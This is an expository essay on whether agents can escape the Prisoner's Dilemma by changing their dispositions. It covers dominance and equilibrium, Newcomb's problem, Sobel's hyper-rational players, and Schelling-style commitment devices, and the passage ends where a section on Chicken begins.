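# Whether an agent can escape a bad game by changing its own dispositions

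## The Prisoner's Dilemma and what would count as escaping it

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both refused. It belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Philosophers care about it because the players seem to make no mistake and yet do badly. Some have proposed that if people who always choose what is best for themselves do badly, a person might do better by becoming someone who chooses differently. That might mean binding oneself in advance, acquiring a cooperative character, coming to want other things, or reasoning by another rule.

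In the story that gives the Prisoner's Dilemma its name, two accomplices in a bank robbery sit in separate cells, and a prosecutor makes both the same offer (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997). If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners for an audience of psychologists.

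A Prisoner's Dilemma need not involve crime. Ordinary trade has the same structure whenever nobody enforces the bargain. Suppose Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would most like to have two caps. Each can keep their cap or hand it over. Whatever Rose does, Bill is better off keeping his, and the same goes for Rose. But if both keep their caps, each is worse off than if they had swapped.

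### The payoff table

Staying silent is called "cooperating" (with the accomplice) and confessing is called "defecting". The philosopher Macintosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, scores the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Each cell lists Row's payoff first, then Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

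If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. One act *strictly dominates* another when it gives a better result whatever the other players do, so defecting strictly dominates cooperating for Row and, by symmetry, for Column. Row can work this out from Row's own payoffs, without knowing anything about Column's motives or reasoning.

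A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, since a player who switches alone drops from 2 to 1. In every other outcome, at least one player is cooperating and would gain by defecting, rising from 3 to 4 if the other player cooperates and from 1 to 2 if the other defects.

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Going from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, since each player's payoff rises from 2 to 3. No Pareto improvement is possible from the other three outcomes, because any move away from them would make at least one player worse off. The players, each acting for good reasons, therefore reach the only outcome in the table that they could both agree to leave.

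So far, only the order of the payoffs matters. If their sizes count too, the table shows that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does.

### What the payoffs include

The payoffs in the table stand for everything a player cares about, including but not limited to prison time. Some people would rather serve a short sentence than walk free at a friend's expense, but then their payoffs are different from the ones in the table. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, distinguishes modelling a game, which means writing down the options, the information and the payoffs with all motives counted, from analysing it, which means working out what players with those payoffs will do. Loyalty and guilt belong in the model, so a theorist who brings them up during the analysis is no longer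 analysing the same game.

Suppose Row would feel bad enough about exploiting a cooperator to lower the payoff for it from 4 to 2.5, and Column would too. Each now prefers to cooperate with a cooperator, so mutual cooperation becomes a second equilibrium beside mutual defection. The new game is a stag hunt, a different and easier problem because each player needs only some assurance that the other will cooperate.

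The economist Ken Binmore goes further. According to Lehtinen, he treats payoffs as *revealed preferences*, so the theorist assigns one outcome a 4 and another a 3 because the player would choose the first over the second. On this view, a player who cooperated would show that the game was never a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), Binmore calls the analysis of the game "trivial" and the attempts to refute it fallacies.

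Lehtinen agrees that players in a real Prisoner's Dilemma should defect but rejects this argument for defecting. Players never choose among all four outcomes, since each controls only one of the two moves, and an observer sees only the choices they actually make. Their moves in the game therefore cannot define their payoffs. On Lehtinen's view, payoffs represent preferences, and players should defect because dominance is a compelling reason to do so.

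If payoffs merely recorded choices, an agent who prefers to defect but is disposed to cooperate would be impossible by definition, and most proposals for escaping the dilemma would fail. If preferences are distinct from choices, such an agent is at least possible, and it is an open question whether it would be rational.

### Newcomb's problem and two kinds of expected value

An agent can use dominance to choose an act from the table without considering probabilities. When an agent must weigh probabilities, the usual rule is to choose the act with the highest *expected value*, which is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by how likely it is. "How likely" can be read in two ways, and the two readings lead to different choices in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*.

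An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding £1,000 and an opaque one holding either £1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put £1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The agent knows all this, and the contents can no longer change.

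*Evidential* expected value weights each state of the world by its probability given the act, so that the act counts as evidence about the state. In symbols it is the sum, over the states S, of P(S given the act) times the value of doing the act in S. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works the sum out for an agent who is 95% sure that the forecast is right:

- One box: 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000
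- Both boxes: 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

*Causal* expected value counts only what the act can bring about. The choice cannot affect a box that the predictor has already filled or left empty, so the million has the same probability, p, on either option:

- One box: p × 1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both yields £1,000 more for every value of p, which is the dominance argument again. According to evidential decision theory, one should maximize the first quantity, and according to causal decision theory, the second. Roughly, the evidential theorist picks the act that would be the best news, and the causal theorist picks the act with the best effects.

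People who take one box point out that they nearly always leave with £1,000,000. Causal theorists answer that those people were lucky in what the predictor offered them, because they faced a choice between £1,000,000 and £1,001,000 and took the smaller sum. They also ask the agent to imagine a well-meaning friend who can see into the opaque box. The friend would advise taking both boxes whatever was inside, so the agent can follow the advice without hearing it. Philosophers have argued about this for over fifty years without agreeing. The puzzle bears on the Prisoner's Dilemma because two players who think alike can each treat their own choice as evidence about the other's.

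According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a causal theorist can concede that a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box. If the person has this disposition before the forecast, it causes the predictor to put the million in. The theorist can still hold that taking one box, when the moment comes, is irrational. On this view, it may be rational to become an agent who will act irrationally. Much of the later argument depends on whether this position is coherent.

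### Ways out of the dilemma

"Escaping" a bad game can mean several things, and writers on the subject do not always keep them apart.

- *Choosing differently in the same game.* The table stays as it is and the player cooperates anyway, having decided that the dominance argument is not the last word. Binmore and the economist Robert Sugden think this hopeless, since mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the game. (Jordan Howard Sobel's hyper-rational players, who know a great deal about the game and about each other, defect too.) In *Structures of interaction and theories of practical rationality*, by contrast, a person who declines to maximize in such a situation counts as cooperating, or as trying to.
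- *Changing the options or the payoffs.* Suppose both players hand a third party a deposit worth 2, which a defector forfeits. A lone defector now gets 2 instead of 4, mutual defection yields 0 each, and cooperation dominates. A contract with penalties does the same work.
- *Changing one's preferences.* The agent comes to care about something else, such as not letting a cooperator down, and then does what it most wants.
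- *Changing one's decision procedure.* The agent's wants stay put and the rule that leads from wants to acts changes. An agent who would still rather have the 4 might acquire a settled disposition to cooperate with cooperators.
- *Being read by others before they choose.* The philosopher David Gauthier calls a player transparent if others can see its intentions completely, and suggests that people are at least "translucent". Being readable does nothing for a defector, whom others will simply recognize as one. It matters in combination with one of the other changes, because it allows a change in one player to alter what another player does.

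### "That is a different game"

Game theorists have a standing objection to most of this list. Options and payoffs partly define a game, so a player who faces new ones has left the Prisoner's Dilemma without solving it. Beckmann (2005), in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, presses this objection against Gauthier. If a disposition is a free and credible form of commitment, ordinary game theory can represent it by adding an earlier move at which the player chooses whether to adopt it. Beckmann argues that a theorist who brings dispositions into the analysis without including them in the game misunderstands what a game is, and that including them dissolves the dilemma "rather than solving it".

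The objection is right about how to classify games, and it rules out the common trick of quietly changing the payoffs and then claiming that rational players cooperate after all. But it does not show that self-change is pointless. A prisoner who could take a pill that turned both players into reliable cooperators would hardly refuse it because the resulting game was no longer called a Prisoner's Dilemma. To meet the objection, the model has to include the pill. Taking it must then be justified as a move in a larger game that includes the chance to change, whatever the others can find out about the change, and the original choice at the end.

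Larger games are often no kinder than the small one. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The one with the later crop must decide first whether to help with today's harvest, and the other decides tomorrow whether to return the favour. The second farmer can therefore make a plan that depends on what the first one does. With the payoffs used above, and the first farmer's payoff written first, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's table for this game becomes:

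| | Help regardless | Never help | Do as the first did | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First farmer helps | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First farmer does not help | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Defection no longer dominates for the first farmer, who does better by helping if the second will return the favour. Yet the only equilibrium is still the one in which nobody helps. Once the second farmer's corn is in, he gets 3 by keeping to the plan "do as the first did" and 4 by dropping it. The first farmer expects him to drop it and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests. If the second farmer could fix the plan beforehand, and the first could see that it was fixed, the first would help, because he would get 3 instead of 2.

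Three questions about any proposed escape come out of this example.

The agent may not be able to change its disposition at all. A farmer can easily say "I will return the favour", but saying it does not make the farmer disposed to do it. Beckmann doubts that real people can deliberate freely about which disposition to have and, a moment later, be as firmly bound by it as if they had never had the choice.

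Becoming cooperative benefits a prisoner only if it changes what the other prisoner does. If nobody can learn of the change, the prisoner simply loses 1. If the partner can learn of it, the payoffs in the table determine how much more likely the partner must become to cooperate. A defector whose partner cooperates with probability q expects 2 + 2q, while an unconditional cooperator whose partner cooperates with probability r expects 1 + 2r. The change is therefore worthwhile only if r exceeds q by more than one half. A conditional cooperator, who defects against defectors, runs less risk but must be able to tell cooperators from defectors.

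A change of disposition might not hold when the time comes to act. Here Macintosh divides the dilemma into two problems. The first is whether it is rational to give a credible guarantee that one will reciprocate, and the second is whether it is rational to reciprocate once the guarantee has secured the other player's cooperation. An irrevocable mechanism that forced the agent to cooperate would ensure that the guarantee was kept. Macintosh objects that the agent would then no longer be choosing rationally, only carrying out what an earlier choice had made unavoidable.

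## Hyper-rational players and the defence of their bad results

The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel imagined hyper-rational players who share all the relevant information and reason without mistakes. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, they still end up with 2 each when both could have had 3. Real people might do this badly because they are ignorant, suspicious or confused, but Sobel's players are none of these. In some other games, they cannot reach a decision at all. Sobel accepted both results but denied that either shows anything wrong with how the players reason.

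### What the players know and how they choose

Sobel's games have finitely many players, who each choose once without seeing the others' choices. Each player has a finite list of strategies and assigns an expected value to every possible combination of the players' choices.

In *Interaction Problems for Utility Maximizers*, Sobel (1975) assumes that nobody in a hyper-rational community has private information that bears on the choice. Everyone knows the payoffs, knows that the others are maximizers too, and knows that the others know all this. In *Accounting for the “Tragedy” in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Tilley (1994) makes similar assumptions and points out that such a player can reproduce the reasoning behind any other player's decision.

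The players' only rule is to choose the strategy with the highest causal expected value. Sobel (1976) explains in *Utility Maximizers in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemmas* that a player starts with how likely a result is regardless of the act, then adjusts for any influence the act would have on it.

A game *resolves* when this rule, together with what everyone knows, singles out a strategy for each player. It can resolve only in a Nash equilibrium, because a player who could gain by switching would see this and switch. But a game can have an equilibrium and still not resolve.

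### Why they defect

Row's act has no influence on Column's, so the probability q that Column will cooperate is the same whichever act Row is considering. Cooperating is then worth 1 + 2q and defecting 2 + 2q, so Row defects. Column reasons the same way and defects too.

Row didn't need to know anything about Column for this, but in other games the bad result depends on such knowledge. Suppose that only Row feels guilty about exploiting a cooperator, so that Row's payoff for it falls from 4 to 2.5. Row would now rather cooperate with a cooperator. But Column still does better by defecting whatever Row does, and Row can work this out, so Row defects as well and both get 2. Tilley uses a game of this kind to show that the bad result doesn't require both players to have a dominant strategy. If Row knew nothing of Column's payoffs, Row might reasonably cooperate, and would then get 1.

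Sobel rejected an argument from David Gauthier's early work that equally rational and equally informed players can achieve mutual cooperation. According to the argument, Column is bound to decide as Row does, so Row can treat the decision as a joint one and pick mutual cooperation. The two players will in fact do the same thing, but it doesn't follow that Column would do whatever Row did. Row is able to make a mistake, even though a perfectly rational Row never will. If Row did make one, Column would still do the reasonable thing and would expect Row to do the same.

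Sobel argued that repeated play doesn't help them either. The philosopher David Braybrooke had suggested that maximizers who met repeatedly could show each other they were ready to reciprocate, and so build trust. Sobel replied that hyper-rational players cannot teach each other anything in this way, because they can already work out what the others will do without learning it from past behaviour. He applied the point to series of any length, known or unknown, and to coordination games as well as dilemmas.

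*The Success of Hyperrational Utility Maximizers in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1989) disputes this for cases in which mutual defection is a disaster. Defecting on the first move makes disaster almost certain. Cooperating on that move could lead to a slightly worse disaster, but the probability is much lower, so a player who wants above all to avoid disaster should cooperate. The paper admits that this principle doesn't cover dilemmas in which the losses are bad but not disastrous. The principle also suits people who can rank the probabilities but can't put numbers on them, whereas Sobel's players are supposed to be able to predict one another.

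### When they cannot decide

The players in a Prisoner's Dilemma at least know what to do. That isn't so in the coordination game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, where Ann and Bob each choose between two options and get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Ann should choose the first option if she thinks Bob is more likely to choose it, and Bob will choose it if he thinks Ann is more likely to. Neither has private information to break the tie, so their reasoning is circular.

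Ordinary people solve such problems all the time because, as the philosopher J. L. Mackie observed, one person usually happens to move first and the other adapts. Sobel replies that hyper-rational maximizers "never just happen to move, they need reasons". He also doubts that talking would be enough. Suppose one player says "I pushed red". The other can rely on this if they both value telling the truth, but the description of a maximizer doesn't include that motive. Sobel asks how else they could know that the statement is true, and doesn't find a way.

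More surprisingly, he thinks they are stuck even when one way of matching is better for both. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and 0 if they fail to match. If p is the probability that the other chooses High, High is worth 2p and Low is worth 1 − p, so High is better when p is above one third. Sobel's players have no basis for assuming that it is, though nearly everyone would say it obviously is. Row can expect High from Column only if Column has a reason to choose it, and Column has a reason only if Column expects High from Row. Sobel rejects the thought "we both do best with High, so we will both choose it" as the joint-decision argument again. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* makes the more general point that when a game has several equilibria, some process has to lead the players to expect the same one. Shared experience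 or a conspicuous label may do this for people, but neither appears in the payoff table.

Sobel also argues that a game with only one equilibrium can fail to resolve. The following game, in which Column pays Row whatever Row wins, fits the figures in his argument. The table shows Row's winnings.

| | Column plays C1 | Column plays C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays R1 | 1 | 3 |
| Row plays R2 | 3 | −1 |

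The game's only equilibrium is in *mixed* strategies, which means that the players choose at random with set probabilities. Row plays R1 with probability 2/3, and Column plays C1 with probability 2/3. The game can resolve only at this equilibrium, so suppose that it does.

1. Column knows Row's strategy. C1 costs Column (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 3) = 5/3 on average, and C2 costs (2/3 × 3) + (1/3 × −1) = 5/3. Column therefore has no reason to prefer any strategy to any other.
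2. Row knows this, and so treats C1 and C2 as equally likely.
3. R1 is now worth 2 to Row, R2 is worth 1, and the equilibrium mixture is worth 5/3. Row should simply play R1.

This contradicts the supposition, so the game doesn't resolve. The second step is the weak one, because it isn't obvious that Row must treat an indifferent opponent's options as equally likely. Tilley, who considers only unmixed strategies, lets an indifferent player choose arbitrarily and still counts the game as solvable. Sobel's standard for a resolution is stricter, because he requires the players' rule to determine what they do. He suspected that every game with a single equilibrium in unmixed strategies resolves, but he admitted that he couldn't explain how and withdrew an earlier explanation.

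A lottery often helps players coordinate. MacIntosh (1992), in *Buridan and the Circumstances of Justice*, describes two friends who would both rather go out together than alone. One prefers the cinema and the other the library. They can agree to split their evenings equally, but that doesn't settle where to go tonight, so they need to toss a coin. MacIntosh thinks it rational for them to accept the result. He also argues that some coordination problems have no rational solution even when the players can talk freely and have full information.

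### Two other meanings of "hyper-rational"

The social theorist Jon Elster uses "hyperrationality" to mean too much faith in the power of reason to settle questions. His main example in *Solomonic Judgements* (1989) is a custody dispute. A court may spend so long finding out which parent would be better for a child that the inquiry harms the child more than the wrong choice would have, and tossing a coin might be kinder. Elster is criticizing people who won't admit when reason gives no answer. Sobel's players don't make this mistake, because they know when their rule gives none.

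Eshaghi Gordji and Askari (2018), in *Hyper-rational choice theory*, call someone hyper-rational if they consider other people's gains and losses as well as their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who wants the other to gain should cooperate, because cooperating gives the other 2 more, whatever the other does. A player who wants the other to lose should defect. They conclude that the game has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and that the choice between them depends on factors such as whether the players are friends or enemies. Askari, Eshaghi Gordji and Park (2019), in *The behavioral model and game theory*, add that such preferences may be *intransitive*, so someone could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

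This may describe how some people choose, but it doesn't show that Sobel's players could cooperate. Someone who wants to benefit the other player has different payoffs and so is playing a different game.

### The charge against maximizing

Sobel quotes Braybrooke's suggestion that maximizing is "collectively self-defeating in its own terms" and is therefore an inadequate conception of rationality. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

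1. Agents who are fully rational should do well by their own standards, at least when they have good information and make no mistakes.
2. Hyper-rational maximizers have the information and make no mistakes, but they predictably do badly. They get 2 each where 3 each was possible, and sometimes they can't decide at all.
3. They do badly because they are maximizers. Agents who reasoned differently, and met others like themselves, would do better.
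4. So maximizing is not what full rationality consists in.

The idealization strengthens this argument because it rules out other causes of the bad result. Tilley adds that the players' result can trouble us only if we think of them as human, since nothing bad can happen to a theoretical abstraction.

The psychologist Colman (2003) argues that orthodox conceptions of rationality must be deficient, because people in experiments cooperate more, and earn more, than strict rationality would allow. The higher earnings don't show that the cooperators chose well, since a cooperator whose partner also cooperated got 3 and could have had 4 by defecting. Some of them may also have cared about their partners, in which case the payoffs on the experimenter's sheet were not their real payoffs.

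### The defence

A defender of maximizing can start by pointing out that although the two players together could have reached 3 each, neither could choose that outcome alone. A player whose partner is going to defect can get 2 by defecting or 1 by cooperating, and so defects. The third step in the charge therefore compares two whole populations. If only one maximizer became a cooperator, that player would drop to 1, so each needs the other player to change in order to do better.

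Sometimes, though, an individual would do better as another sort of agent, for instance because other people can recognize maximizers and treat them worse. Sobel considers the suggestion that maximizers would then choose to stop being maximizers, and denies that this would show anything wrong with maximizing. He distinguishes criticizing a theory of rational choice for what it tells people to do from pointing out that being the kind of person who follows it has bad effects. He does object to the content of the standard theory, which requires, for example, that if someone ranks B between A and C, there must be some gamble between A and C that they find exactly as good as B. Sobel sees nothing irrational in a person who prefers B to every gamble with less than an even chance of C, prefers every other gamble to B, and so is never indifferent.

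Sobel gives a simpler illustration in his later *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*. Someone who is sure that only people who don't want wealth ever get it might be wise to get rid of their own desire for it, if they could. But they may still want wealth for what it is and what it makes possible, and go on wanting it however long they think about it. Sobel concludes that the desire can be rational even though having it doesn't benefit them. He says the same of beliefs, since a comforting belief can do a person good without being reasonable.

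The example is convincing about desires and beliefs, which most people would judge by their objects. It is less convincing about ways of choosing. The whole point of choosing well is to get what one wants, so the critic can fairly ask what else a way of choosing should be judged by. Sobel has to reply that it should be judged by how well it responds to the merits of the options the agent faces, and the critic doesn't accept that this is the only test.

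Sobel needs a separate answer for the cases in which the players can't decide, because the rule recommends nothing there. He again denies that the theory is at fault. A theory can be right about what makes a choice rational without guaranteeing that every situation contains a rational choice, and he argues that Gauthier's alternative has the same gaps wherever agreements are impossible. That answers Gauthier, but the High and Low game remains awkward, because it is natural to suspect an account of perfect rationality if a perfectly rational player can't see what to do when every sensible person can.

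### Why perfect agents might need coercion

Sobel thought real situations approach his games but probably never match them exactly. He didn't offer the games as advice, but hoped the players' troubles would help to explain, and partly justify, institutions that force people to do things.

Sobel argued in 1972 that even perfectly good and wise people might need coercion to live together, though many philosophers have believed they could do without it. The players in his argument are hyper-rational act-utilitarians, who all want the greatest total happiness, so selfishness cannot be what makes coercion necessary for them.

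A case with two drivers shows how this is possible. Each gets 1 if they keep to the same side of the road, whichever side it is, and 0 if they don't. If an authority merely announces that everyone should keep right, each driver has a reason to obey only if the other will, so their reasoning is still circular. But if the authority also imposes a penalty of 1.5 for driving on the left, even a driver who is certain that the other will keep left gets 0 by keeping right and −0.5 by keeping left. Keeping right is then better whatever the other does, so both keep right and neither is penalised. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a large enough penalty for defecting works the same way.

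If this is right, people can submit to a coercive rule without admitting to any vice or stupidity. A theory of institutions should then explain the players' failure. A theory on which perfect agents always succeeded would make such institutions look like only a remedy for human weakness.

Sobel's argument shows that perfect agents could need coercion, which is much weaker than showing that actual people need the coercion they live under. People have habits and happen to move first, so they can often manage without penalties where Sobel's players could not. If the players also have to agree on one of several possible rulers, they face another coordination problem, and MacIntosh argues that such problems threaten the Hobbesian solution (a state that punishes defectors) as much as they threaten Gauthier's voluntary one. Sobel's case is therefore strongest where an authority already exists.

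### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The same dispute arises over Newcomb's problem, where people who take only the opaque box (one-boxers) ask those who take both (two-boxers) why they aren't rich if they are so clever.

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, answered that if someone is good at predicting what people will do, and pays them handsomely for being predictably irrational, then irrational people will do well. David Lewis gave much the same reply in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He argued that the two-boxers never had a chance to take the million, because it wasn't there when they chose. The predictor had reserved it for people who were going to choose irrationally.

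To see what the two sides disagree about, suppose that 1,000 people of each kind face a predictor who is right 95% of the time.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 950 people get £1,000,000 | 50 people get £0 | £950,000 |
| Two-boxers | 50 people get £1,001,000 | 950 people get £1,000 | £51,000 |

One-boxers are far richer on average. But among people whose box had the same contents, whether full or empty, two-boxers did better by £1,000. Causal theorists say that only this comparison is fair, because it compares people who had the same opportunities. One-boxers reply that the predictor left the box empty *because* it foresaw that the person would take both, so treating the contents as bad luck leaves out the main cost of being a two-boxer.

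Preston Greene argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) that decision theories should be judged by how well the agents who use them do, and he wants to compare them experimentally. He is looking for a theory whose followers get rich in Newcomb's problem and also do well elsewhere. He thinks evidential decision theory falls short because its success in Newcomb's problem doesn't carry over to other cases. Ian Wells defends the causal side in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019). He argues that comparing how followers of the two theories do in Newcomb's problem is unfair because they don't have equal opportunities. He then constructs a different problem in which, he says, the opportunities are equal and the followers of evidential decision theory end up poorer.

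The causal theorists are right that the one-boxers' wealth doesn't settle the dispute by itself. Both sides agree that one-boxers end up richer, but disagree about whether an agent should get credit for a box that was full before they chose. Still, if success never counts, it is hard to say why anyone should want to be rational. Greene's approach at least answers that, although it needs some limit on which problems count. A predictor could pay £1,000,000 to everyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem and nothing to anyone else, and the two-boxers would then be richer.

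## Commitment and precommitment: what binding oneself can and cannot do

An authority imposes the penalty that keeps Sobel's two drivers driving on the right. A player without such an authority might still arrange a penalty for itself, or remove one of its own options, and so give the other player a new reason to cooperate.

The economist Thomas Schelling put this idea at the centre of the study of bargaining. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows how much the buyer wants the house and expects them to go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, and will lose $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to them, so the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling concluded that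 "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

A *commitment* is a step that rules out a later choice, guarantees it or lowers its payoff. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, calls it a strategic move because it works by changing what the other player expects. The other player still makes the final decision, so the commitment helps only if that player learns of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will retaliate automatically against any attack, but keeps it secret. The machine therefore deters nobody, and it destroys the world when an attack comes.

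A *precommitment* is an act meant to constrain one's own later choice. Homer's Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. Jon Elster made this the standard example in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On his definition, people bind themselves when they do something now to make it more likely that they will carry out a particular decision later. The act must also set some process going in the outside world, so a firm decision to sail past would not have been enough. Schelling gives more ordinary examples, such as a dieter who bets that he will keep to his diet and a smoker who takes a holiday deep in the wilderness without cigarettes.

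Precommitment can work even if nobody else knows about it. Ulysses' ropes would have held even if the Sirens had known nothing about them. A player who wants to escape the Prisoner's Dilemma usually needs both precommitment and commitment, because they must prevent themselves from defecting later for the payoff of 4 and let the other player see that they have done so.

### Promises, threats and warnings

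Schelling defines a threat as a claim that one will respond to the other player's action in a way that one would then prefer not to. If one would want to respond that way anyway, he calls the claim a warning. Telling a trespasser that one will call the police is a warning, while telling him that one will shoot is normally a threat. A promise commits one to something that the other player wants and that one would otherwise have a reason not to do. Schelling points out that companies have a legal "right" to be sued. No company wants to be sued, but this right helps it borrow, because nobody would lend to a company that couldn't be sued.

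Threats and promises are both hard to believe because the person who makes them will not want to carry them out when the time comes. But a promise has to be kept when it works, while a threat has to be carried out only when it fails, so a threat can be as large as one likes, provided that people still believe it.

The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa thought that a plausible threat had to hurt the victim more than the person making it. Schelling disagreed, and Slantchev (2014) also sets out to disprove the claim in *National Security Strategy*. For example, the driver of a new car can threaten to ram an old one. If the other driver believes the threat and doesn't want a collision, he gives way, even if repairing the new car would cost more.

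### Binding oneself in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose Column visibly commits to cooperating whatever Row does. Row can get 3 by cooperating or 4 by defecting, so Row defects and Column gets 1. The commitment removes Row's fear of being exploited but not Row's temptation to exploit Column.

If Column instead commits to matching Row's move, as Hume's second farmer needed to do, Row gets 3 by cooperating and only 2 by defecting, so Row cooperates.

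| Column's visible commitment | Row's payoff for cooperating | Row's payoff for defecting | Row's choice | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Column defects) | 1 | 2 | Defect | 2 |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 4 | Defect | 1 |
| Match Row's move | 3 | 2 | Cooperate | 3 |

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that a commitment to cooperate if and only if the other player does would solve the dilemma. In Schelling's terms, this commitment combines a promise with a warning. If Column makes it, Row will believe the warning, because Column would defect against a defector anyway. The promise needs enforcement, because Column would get 4 by defecting against a cooperator and only 3 by cooperating. Any penalty larger than 1 for breaking the promise is enough. With a smaller penalty, Column would still prefer to defect, and Row, seeing this, would defect too.

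Row doesn't have to be certain that the commitment will hold. If Row thinks it will hold with probability c, and that Column will otherwise defect, then cooperating is worth 3c + 1(1 − c) = 1 + 2c. Defecting is worth 2 either way. Row therefore cooperates if c is more than one half.

A matching commitment can change Row's choice only if Row learns of it before choosing. Suppose Row notices it with probability v and otherwise defects. Column's expected payoff is then 3v + 2(1 − v) = 2 + v, which is never less than the 2 Column would have got without it. If Row doesn't notice, a matching commitment leaves Column no worse off, provided the device itself takes no resources, whereas an unconditional commitment lowers Column's payoff by 1. The matching commitment does leave Column worse off if Row would have cooperated anyway, out of trust or by mistake, because Column then gets 3 when it could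 have had 4.

The hardest requirement to meet is that Column must be able to respond to what Row does. Column can do this if Row moves first, as the first of Hume's farmers does. The prisoners choose at the same time, so Column has no earlier move to respond to. Schelling concluded that in this case both players need to be able to make enforceable promises.

Two players can each commit to cooperating on condition that the other does too. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes earlier work in which such conditional commitments make mutual cooperation a stable equilibrium. But these commitments can be difficult even to define, because each refers to the other. The players also have to show each other their strategies or, if they are programs that can read one another, their source code. The paper warns that this disclosure may be impractical.

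### External devices and internal ones

Most of Schelling's devices are external, such as contracts, which the parties can often cancel. In the house example, the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so they might as well accept. Schelling's remedy is to choose a third party whom the seller can't easily reach.

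A commitment device works better when the person it binds can't undo it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two poachers are after a rare antelope. One drives it towards the other, who shoots it and loads it onto a truck. The shooter promises to share the money, but could drive away instead. So the first poacher fits the truck with an alarm that only he can switch off. The shooter should welcome the alarm, because without it his partner would never have agreed to the hunt.

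Hostages can also make a promise credible. Schelling suggested that the United States could reassure the Soviet Union by sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia, with each new class arriving before the last one left. He saw that this might still not reassure the Russians, because whoever gives hostages may be unable to prove that he cares about them, as with a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court.

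Burning one's bridges avoids this difficulty because it removes the option altogether. In the traditional story, the conquistador Cortés burned his ships in Mexico in full view of the Aztecs, so his soldiers had to fight and the Aztecs knew it.

Sometimes the players can make the temptation smaller instead. Suppose two people will each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives first risks being cheated, so Schelling has them pay in small instalments, and neither risks more than one instalment at a time. This helps people who value the rest of the arrangement. It would not help Sobel's players, who would see that the last instalment was a Prisoner's Dilemma and reason backwards from there. Reputation has the same limits, since it can support a commitment only if there will be later dealings and a good name is worth more than cheating now.

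Resolve and emotion are internal commitment devices that need no lawyer or third party, but other people can't inspect them, and resolve in particular can disappear as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Schelling imagines a man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A person can pretend to be vengeful to make others fear revenge, but Schelling suspects that seeming vengeful works best for people who really are.

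None of these devices determines what kind of agent is choosing. A Column bound by a contract may still want the 4, and will take it if the contract has a loophole. Schelling recommends leaving as little as possible to anyone's judgement, because people find ingenious ways to reinterpret a commitment that has started to hurt them. A different Column would keep the agreement without a contract, either because it no longer wanted the 4 or because it didn't act on that wish. Such an agent can be relied on even in situations that nobody foresaw when drafting the terms. But the other player, who could read a contract, may not be able to tell whether Column is this kind of agent.

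### Chicken and the rush to commit

The power to bind oneself is not always good for the players as a group. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each would like the other to be the one who swerves. Exchanging the two lowest payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma produces this game:

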